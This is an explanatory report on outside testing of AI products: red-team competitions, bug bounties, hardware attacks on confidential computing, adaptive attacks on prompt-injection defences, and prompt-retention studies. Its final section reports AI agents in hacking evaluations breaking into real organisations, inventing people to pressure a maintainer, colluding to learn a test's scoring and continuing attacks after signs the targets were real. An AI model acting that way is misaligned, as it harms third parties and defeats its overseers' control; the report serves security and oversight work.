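| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Share of 2,679 selected attacks that worked in a rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

For the last row, the researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all 13. Claude Opus 4.5 does better on all three measures, but the difference is seventeenfold on the first and less than threefold on the second. The overall rate can be low even if attacks often work in one scenario, so a customer worried about one harm should check the result for the closest scenario.

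These percentages are not comparable with the 50 per cent for ChatGPT Agent, which is how often a complete chain worked. The competition's attempts include every draft that a participant tried and abandoned.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent on Kimi K2. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant.

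Attacks transferred mainly from strong models to weak ones. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If misuse safeguards follow the same pattern, an attacker would gain little by practising on a weak model before attacking a strong one.

The skill of individual participants mattered too. One person contributed all 63 versions of an attack that worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is another reason to ask who will do the work before hiring a firm.

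Real attackers would usually have a harder task than the participants, who could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on a model's vulnerability within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because more skilled attackers could have done better. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, but a customer's product may use it. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were tested, although the involvement of rival companies and government institutes makes it less likely that one company shaped the results.

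The models date from 2025, so these rates are not a sound basis for choosing a product now. In the rerun, the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16 per cent of the selected attacks, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in production, which comes closer to testing complete products.

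### A fixed test, a continuing one or a bug bounty

The owner of an AI product can hire a team to test it for a few weeks, keep a team testing it as it changes, or pay outsiders for each flaw they report.

| | Fixed engagement | Continuing engagement | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | One team, for an agreed period | One team that returns as the product changes | Anyone who accepts the rules |
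| Usual access | Whatever the contract allows | The same, plus growing knowledge of the system | What any customer has |
| What earns the fee | Agreed work | Agreed work | An accepted report |
| Main strength | Covers an agreed list and records failed attacks | Tests fixes and new versions | Brings in many people with different ideas |
| Main weakness | Results go out of date | The team may start to share the owner's assumptions | The owner rarely learns what people tried without success |

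NIST says that because penetration tests are expensive and risky, one a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. An AI product may change much more often than that, so the shop could save the attacks from its yearly test and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool. This would show whether old attacks had started to work again, but it would not find new kinds.

OpenAI combines several kinds of outside testing. Its collaboration with the UK AISI was ongoing, and Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* describes continuous attacks on OpenAI's own networks by the security firm SpecterOps. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security sprint with another firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses alongside OpenAI's staff.

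Bug bounties suit some flaws better than others. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that in 2023 OpenAI paid up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded model safety problems, arguing that these were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts agent hijacking if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for some of them.

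The 50 per cent threshold makes reports easier for engineers to reproduce, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of harm. If an e-mail hijacks one agent in ten, an attacker who reaches a thousand agents can expect to control about a hundred. CAISI's chain would have been borderline under this rule, although its conventional flaws might have qualified for the separate security bounty. According to the writer Tom Quinn, the safety programme paid at most $7,500 when it began, while the security programme, which covered conventional flaws, paid up to $100,000.

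On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. The maximum base payment for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000. OpenAI will apply the new ranges to reports it has not yet paid for and make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days.

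The bonuses reward a good report, loyalty to the programme and work on priority targets such as new features. In an example from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, a researcher who finds an exceptional flaw gets 30 per cent more because the feature is new and 15 per cent more for the quality of the report. The total of $171,925 implies another 15 per cent for loyalty. Paying more for new features is sensible because fewer people have tested them.

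Rewarding good reports may also reduce the work of checking bad ones. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI has not said it changed its rewards for this reason, but any owner who opens a bounty needs staff who can reproduce each claim and reject the false ones. The shop probably has too few engineers for that, so it should start with a fixed test and add a bounty only when somebody has time to read the reports.

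## Academic and other uncommissioned research

Penetration testers and bounty hunters work within rules that the owner wrote or accepted. If the rules exclude the server room, their tests can't show what an intruder could do there. Researchers without a contract choose their own questions. They can spend months attacking an assumption that the owner placed out of scope and publish a result the owner would rather not disclose, in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The owner rarely helps them, so they work with what any customer can see or with equipment they can buy.

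### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Cloud companies sell access to trusted execution environments (TEEs) as "confidential computing". Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. WhatsApp's Private Processing relies on SEV-SNP. Nvidia has extended the idea to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. According to Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail*, customers expect their data to stay private and unaltered, and the computation to be correct.

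The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory modules, which plug into the same board. Intel and AMD assume that nobody tampers with that board. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that involve such tampering. Each team built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
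| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory addresses | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU protection by way of stolen Intel keys |

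Recorded encrypted traffic can reveal secrets, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), a later paper on countermeasures, explains why. Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeated at an address therefore knows that the same value has come back. According to Intel (2025), the researchers used this to build a dictionary that translates ciphertext into data, which is practical when the data can take only a few values. Some of the values a processor handles while computing a digital signature have this narrow range, and enough of them reveal the signing key.

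Battering RAM's interposer alters memory traffic so that two addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address they control.

The TEE.fail team extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that counted as fully trusted and up to date. Anyone who holds such a key can sign an attestation for a machine that has no protection. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the stolen keys also let them defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE. A customer who checked the attestation would have found it valid and sent her prompts to a machine whose operator could read them. The result on AMD's processors was narrower. The team took signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, even when an AMD option that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor was switched on.

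The low cost of the equipment may matter more than the cryptography. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) compared its $50 device with commercial interposers that cost more than $150,000. The TEE.fail equipment used second-hand parts and was within reach of a hobbyist. An owner could no longer dismiss such attacks on the grounds that they needed a specialist laboratory.

All three teams experimented on machines to which they had full access. Their work shows what an attacker with physical access to a server can do, but they did not test how hard it would be to get an interposer past the guards at a Meta or Google data centre.

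### When "out of scope" is a fair reply

Intel answered that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned any mitigation. Intel's reply accurately describes what the chip makers promise, but its value to a customer depends on which attackers the customer is worried about.

The reply is fair for a hospital that trusts its cloud company's buildings and technicians but worries about a hacker who has taken over the software on a shared server. The hacker can't install an interposer over a network, so the hospital still has the protection it wanted.

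Meta claims that it cannot read the data in Private Processing even with physical access, but AMD excludes physical attacks from what its chip is meant to withstand. The protection therefore has to come from other measures, such as guards, records of who has handled each server, and the list of approved devices that NCC Group made a condition of its favourable conclusion. A customer who reads only Meta's assurance might think that the chip provides it. NCC also judged one kind of physical attack improbable, partly because it would need custom tools and expert knowledge. TEE.fail, published two months after NCC's report, describes a different attack, but it makes the argument about custom tools less convincing. It does not weaken the argument that locked doors keep attackers away from the servers.

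The reply is least helpful to a service that accepts any genuine chip, the weakness behind NCC's condition. The attacker may then own the machine, so the assumption of "no physical access" is false.

Vendors also choose the boundary of their threat model partly to preserve performance. *TEE Anchor* points out that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. AMD has sometimes fixed flaws close to the boundary. After the BadRAM attack of December 2024, in which researchers altered the settings chip on a memory module, AMD issued firmware that checks the memory when the machine starts. Battering RAM gets around that check by behaving normally until the machine has started.

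A proper repair would require changing the encryption engine inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for that as of 2026. It proposes instead that an organisation endorse particular TEEs, whichever company made them. This would help against an attacker with a server at home, because nobody has endorsed that machine. It would help less against a dishonest operator who endorses his own machines, so a customer who distrusts the operator needs someone else to endorse them.

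### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Researchers who attack defences for AI models have found the same mistake three times since 2018. The inventors of a defence test it against existing attacks, and it passes. Someone else then breaks it with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

The first results concerned image classifiers. A change to a photograph too small for a person to see can make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Attackers find such changes by calculating how each pixel affects the output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by spoiling the attacker's calculation, so the usual method failed to find images that fooled the classifier, although such images still existed. Using other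 methods, the researchers defeated six of these defences completely and one partly. They did not find this fault in the other two, which both trained the classifier on altered images of this kind.

Developers learned from this that they should try adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the newer defences they examined, although most of the inventors had attempted adaptive attacks. An inventor's own adaptive attack is better than none, but inventors have little reason to spend weeks looking for an attack that would undermine their own paper.

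In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included adding protective instructions to the prompt, retraining the model, filtering text, and planting a secret in the prompt that would show whether an attacker had taken control. Against most of the 12, their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

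The earlier evaluations had two main faults. Many used a fixed collection of attacks, some of them older than the defence, which tests only whether the defence stops known attacks. Others used an automated search but gave it little computing power and did not tailor it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used much stronger searches and also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences for a share of $20,000. The participants did better than the automated attacks.

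The 90 per cent figure is the share of tasks on which the attackers, who could try many versions of an attack, eventually found one that worked. It is therefore not comparable with the 0.5 per cent of single attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. It is closer to a measure of whether a determined attacker can get in at all, which is usually what an owner should care about.

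A weak defence can still be useful because it stops careless attackers. But three rounds of research over seven years, by overlapping teams, give good reason to discount any success rate reported only by a defence's inventor. A buyer can ask whether an outsider has designed an attack specifically for that product, how long they spent and how many tries they had.

Peer review also guarantees little. Reviewers had accepted all nine defences in the 2018 study. They normally judge whether the reported experiments look sound, and they have no time or obligation to invent a better attack. Some security conferences have a separate committee that reruns authors' code, which can confirm that the code produces the published numbers but not that the authors tried hard enough to break their own defence.

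### What two million planted secrets revealed

The shop assumes that its model provider honors its promise not to keep prompts. This is one of the shop's hardest assumptions to test, because neither the shop nor its testers can inspect the provider's computers. In 2026 a security researcher tested this kind of promise from outside, on a scale that no single customer could justify.

A promise of "zero data retention" may cover less than a customer thinks. Atlas Cloud's *Data Retention & Enterprise Zero Data Retention Policy* states that not all of the company's services operate under zero data retention. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on a test of what providers do in practice. From July to November, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing planted web links and login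 details. Each planted link or login appeared in only one prompt, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

The team found evidence of break-ins that exposed data from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred planted keys for Amazon's cloud service, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, and the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

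The hits are not all evidence of the same thing.

| What the team observed | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tried stolen keys within hours, then used them for tens of thousands of requests | An unauthorised person had the prompts | Whether the provider had stored them or an intruder copied them as they arrived |
| A connection in Singapore repeatedly opened links two to three days after the prompts, despite requests not to store data | Somebody had kept the links | Whether they had kept the rest of the prompt |
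| One link turned up weeks later in a workplace chat, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it | The link had reached a place where people share messages | Who posted it, and where they got it |
| Someone tried to download private code that prompts had mentioned | Somebody had extracted more than web links | Who it was, and whether they obtained any code |

The stolen keys are the most alarming result, but they are weak evidence about retention. An intruder could copy prompts as they arrive even if the provider deleted them immediately. The links opened after two days are better evidence, because whoever opened them must have kept them.

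Finding out who had kept it took more work. A prompt may pass through a marketplace that picks a host, then a reseller and the company that built the model. Moore's team could not see inside any of them, so it compared routes. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report, explains that the Singapore pattern appeared when different providers forwarded requests to the cloud of MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own computers. This comparison is convincing because it separates the model from the place where it runs.

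MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and opened some automatically to check for threats. It said that it had not kept full conversations, had since deleted the links and had found no sign, in the requests it examined, that outsiders saw any conversation. The explanation fits the Singapore pattern and may well be true. But in giving it, MiniMax conceded the main point, because a system that stores links from a prompt retains part of the prompt. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that the company's statement did not address the workplace chat or the attempts to download code.

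This dispute shows why a tester might plant a password as well as a link. A company has an innocent reason to open a link automatically but not to log in with somebody else's password, so if someone uses the shop's planted password, that will be much harder to explain away.

These results can't establish a leak rate. The team detected 200 stolen keys from two million prompts, or one in 10,000, but it spread those prompts across many providers, and thieves may not try every key they steal. A provider with no hits may therefore still have leaked keys. The results do show that a setting called "zero data retention" did not reliably prevent other companies in the chain from keeping data. Cybernews reports that resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging, without breaking in.

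Dragos sells security products and gains from the publicity, so the affected companies' reactions are useful corroboration. Atlas Cloud, which had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data out of China, agreed that the link openings followed the transfer to MiniMax. It stopped forwarding requests there and told customers of three models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped three providers and said its own systems had not been breached. According to Network Security Magazine, OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the services it lists, some as a precaution, until they pass a check. It is also starting to run its own tests with planted secrets.

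Moore's post appeared on 19 November, about four months after the first break-in in mid-July. The team needed time to collect evidence and trace the routes, but customers meanwhile kept sending real secrets through the same hosts. Such delays are hard to avoid in research, and they are often longer for academic papers.

### Telling the owner first

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner privately and publish after the fix or after a deadline, whichever comes first. This is a compromise, because publishing immediately informs attackers as well as customers, but if only the owner is told, the flaw may never be fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives owners 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally gives them 45.

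The process worked well for a flaw that researchers at Ben Gurion University found in AI chat services. Many services send a reply one token at a time and encrypt each token, but the size of the encrypted packet reveals the token's length. Someone watching the network traffic could collect the sequence of lengths and have a language model guess the text. The providers had assumed that encryption would hide the reply.

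*Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, by the internet services company Cloudflare, describes its work with the researchers through its public bug bounty. Cloudflare added padding to disguise the token lengths, and customers did not have to do anything. The researchers claimed that in ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29 per cent of replies and identify the topic of 55 per cent. Cloudflare points out that an attacker can't tell which guesses are right, and that accuracy depends on knowing the model's writing style. A real attacker would probably do worse, but the flaw was easy to fix, and even the topic of a medical or legal question can be sensitive.

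The owner doesn't always cooperate. Rebecca Lynch, a security researcher at Nvidia, demonstrated attacks on the AI programming tool Cursor in August 2025. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), she had told its makers, who added some optional safeguards but didn't fix the problems. A deadline matters in such cases because it lets users protect themselves.

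The disclosure procedure suits AI poorly in some respects. A flaw in one language model often works on its competitors, so a researcher may have to contact a dozen companies and wait for the slowest. A model's owner may be unable to patch its tendency to follow hidden instructions. The chip makers planned no fix for the TEE attacks, so a long delay before publication would mainly have kept customers uninformed.

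Deciding whom to name can be just as difficult. Moore's post didn't name MiniMax, and he identified the company later, to Reuters. Withholding a name lowers the risk of accusing the wrong firm in a long chain, but the firm's customers then can't act on the warning.

### Safe harbours

The researchers in these three cases had a legal advantage. They worked on hardware they had full access to, on defences that others had published, or with secrets they had planted themselves. A researcher who wants to test a company's live product needs the company's permission or must risk retaliation.

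In 2013 an English court stopped academics from publishing a paper on weaknesses in car immobilisers after Volkswagen objected. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed. AI companies can also close a researcher's account, which is quicker than going to court. OpenAI switched off its account bans for the UK AI Security Institute, but an uninvited researcher who sends the same prompts looks just like an attacker.

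Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. The paper found that some companies already protected people who reported conventional security flaws, but often did not protect research on how models behave. Some had also reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith, so researchers whose results embarrass the company can rely on the promise much less.

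A criminal could claim to be a researcher. The proposal addresses this by letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, and by judging conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw and avoided harming users. It would not protect someone who jailbreaks a model and then uses the answer to hurt people. But vetting favours researchers at well-known institutions over amateurs, who find many flaws.

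*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for handling AI flaws after they are discovered: a standard reporting form, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared centre that passes each report to every provider it may concern. Such a centre would have been useful for the token-length flaw, which affected many companies at once.

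Researchers have some legal protection in the United States. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and because it was written for research on security flaws, it may not cover studies of a model's bias or dangerous advice. In October 2024, researchers failed to win an exemption for AI research from the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. One reason was that most of the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not have removed.

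Companies can remove those obstacles themselves. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. Coverage still varies by subject. OpenAI's safety bounty, for instance, excludes ordinary jailbreaks, so a researcher should check whether the company's permission covers her subject before she starts.

The shop could publish its own safe harbour in half a page. It would list the systems people may test, ask them to use their own accounts and orders, give an address for reports, and promise not to sue or ban anyone who follows the rules. The shop can't give permission on behalf of its model provider or cloud company, and the page should say so.

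### What researchers leave unexamined

Permission is hard to get, so researchers favour targets they can test without it. They can buy an Intel server or download an open model, but they can't enter a provider's data centre or inspect its staff's access rights. Researchers also gain more professionally from a new attack on a famous product than from re-examining an obscure one, so they are unlikely to study the shop's refund program. The shop can still search the literature on its components, such as the type of processor, the filter and the model provider, to see whether anyone has refuted an assumption it relies on.

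Researchers who work without a contract can still have a stake in what they find. Several researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second* work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, while most of the defences they broke came from universities and other companies. Their results require little trust, because anyone with enough computing power can attack the same defences. But readers can't check in the same way which targets a team considered and rejected, or whether an employer or sponsor influenced the choice.

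## Keeping the test itself from doing harm

Researchers put few other people at risk when they attack their own servers or plant invented secrets, but an AI agent being tested on whether it can break into computers may break into the wrong ones. Such a test therefore needs its own threat model. Assessors usually assume that their own systems are secure, that the test network has no connection to the internet, that the target companies are fictional, and that someone would quickly notice if any of this were false. In 2026 each of these assumptions proved false in at least one case, and agents attacked real organisations.

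### The tests run with Irregular

Irregular builds simulated networks in which developers measure how well their models can hack. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes it as a Tel Aviv firm with about 35 employees and one of the few specialists in this work. It was called Pattern Labs when it and Anthropic wrote the paper on confidential inference. In a typical test, the model has to break into a machine on the simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag.

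On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the software company Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluation runs. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environment. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

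In the most damaging incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

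The figure of six runs in 141,006 is weak evidence of how often an agent will leave an open test network, because Anthropic's post does not report how many of those runs had a working connection.

Other developers reported similar cases over the next seven weeks. The AI Incident Database lists Meta's case, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google's.

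| Developer | Real systems the models broke into | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and a fourth that a later search found | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | One website, whose name matched a fictional target | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside service | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September |

In early August, an Irregular spokesperson called the first three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". But the firm declined to say whether any other client was affected, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. After Google's confirmation, Irregular said that the breaches all four companies had disclosed were part of the same issue, and that it had notified the developers in late July.

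Irregular's statement appears to include Anthropic's fourth incident, which Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The warnings in July can't have covered it, because Anthropic found it only in August. Accounts differ on how much the cases had in common. A column in SC Media says Irregular traced them to one evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents each used a different fictional scenario. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if several scenarios shared one faulty network setting, but that is a guess.

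### Who noticed, and when

The fourth incident dates from January 2026, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until the July review. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed either.

Anthropic's review used an AI agent to search for runs with internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap while collecting transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did) for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for a closer look, and Anthropic found no further incident of similar severity.

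The test also assumed that a model would stop if it realised its target was real, and nobody seems to have examined that assumption. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, since the instructions had misinformed Claude. It revised that view in September, after rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, generally continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The model that had originally stopped after concluding that its target was real continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

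Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. An assessor should take both conclusions seriously. She has more control over the network than over the model's judgement, but she has no reason to rely on that judgement if the isolation fails.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the agents had internet access because staff had connected them on purpose, not because isolation had failed. Staff wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

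Seventeen of the out-of-bounds actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

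In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The false assumption was that the agents would use the internet only to fetch tools. UK AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The instructions named the simulated networks as the target and listed some forbidden systems, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

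The institute noticed the problem sooner than Irregular's clients did. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff stopped every run and isolated the machines. But nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself, and such monitoring might have caught the activity up to three days earlier.

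### The Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach happened in a test run by OpenAI, not an outside assessor, but it is still instructive because the test environment was closed. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) says that the models had no direct internet access. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the solutions to the test. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had reached more outside services than it first reported.

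Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its August technical report. The victim therefore reported the attack before the organisation running the test knew anything was wrong.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their report of 26 August added two things to OpenAI's first account. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. A developer who believed the first account might secure the answers but leave the scoring unchanged.

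The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, so their view of the motive is less well supported than the claim that OpenAI's agents communicated.

### Setting up the test

Before the first run, someone should try every available route to the internet from the machine the agent will use, because the network settings may not show them all. This check would probably have exposed the fault at Irregular. UK AISI's staff would have learned nothing new from it, and OpenAI's environment would probably have passed, so other precautions are needed too.

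If the agent needs outside tools, the assessor can copy them into the test network in advance or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. UK AISI is building finer controls of this kind. The controls should also separate agents from one another, and the assessor should delete accounts, messages and files between runs.

A fictional company needs a domain name that no real company can own, and internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" for this purpose. If an agent might recognise such a name as artificial and behave differently, the assessor can register an ordinary-looking one herself. Similarly, a customer e-mail address that a tester makes up for the online shop's refund assistant may belong to a real person, who then receives a message about £500.

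The instructions should list the permitted targets and prohibit everything else. Anthropic thinks this alone would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its first three incidents. The experiments with Mythos 5 give some reason to doubt that, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

### When to stop

Several of the agents turned to real targets after their intended task became impossible or seemed to. Claude couldn't reach its simulated target in two of Anthropic's first three incidents. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried eight times to leave the exercise without finding a way out, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It then attacked an outsider's machine. The assessor should therefore confirm that the task has a permitted solution,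 give the agent a way to quit, and end the run automatically if the target stops responding.

A run should also end as soon as any traffic heads for an address that is not on the list. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, too long for a person to watch every step, but automated monitoring can do it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A monitor that checks network traffic is harder to mislead this way. Before the test, the assessor can send one forbidden request on purpose to see whether the alarm works and who responds.

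### The assessor's own credentials

Assessors hold access keys, unreleased models and details of unfixed flaws, so attackers target them too. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. It also says a first scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

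The stolen key did little damage because it gave access to very little. An owner can limit the damage from a stolen key by issuing keys that work for only one system, have a spending limit and expire when the test ends. The agents should get separate test accounts, never the assessor's own. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on credentials, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with its outside testers.

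### Records for a later question

Irregular's clients learned of the fault months after some of the runs. The column in SC Media asks whether an assessor in that position could tell a client which of its runs had used the faulty configuration. It recommends a dated record for every run that contains:

- the version of the test environment and the network rules actually in force
- the list of targets
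- the model, and which of its safeguards were on
- whether other clients shared the environment
- a reference to the stored evidence

With such records, Anthropic might have looked up the affected runs instead of searching for signs of them in 141,006 transcripts.

The stored evidence should include full transcripts and network logs. According to the column, investigators reconstructed much of the July breach from about 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered. The model is also evidence, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved. Anthropic's reruns show why, since the transcripts alone made one model look more cautious than it was. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model from its test, which keeps it out of use without destroying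 it. Transcripts may contain data stolen from outsiders, so the contract should specify who can read them and when the assessor will delete them.

The column also proposes two contract terms. The first requires the assessor to notify a client of any serious defect in an environment the client's runs used, even if the defect was found in somebody else's test. Most contracts require notice only when an incident affects the client's own engagement. The second lets the client ask the assessor to check the client's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. A large developer might get this help without such terms, but the shop probably wouldn't.

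### One assessor, many clients

When several developers use the same assessor, each benefits from what the assessor learned with the others, and one repair protects them all, but one mistake can also affect them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Until Irregular explained the common cause, the public could easily have thought four companies had separately lost control. Test results across the industry may also be suspect, since a model with unexpected internet access might have found help that its score doesn't reflect.

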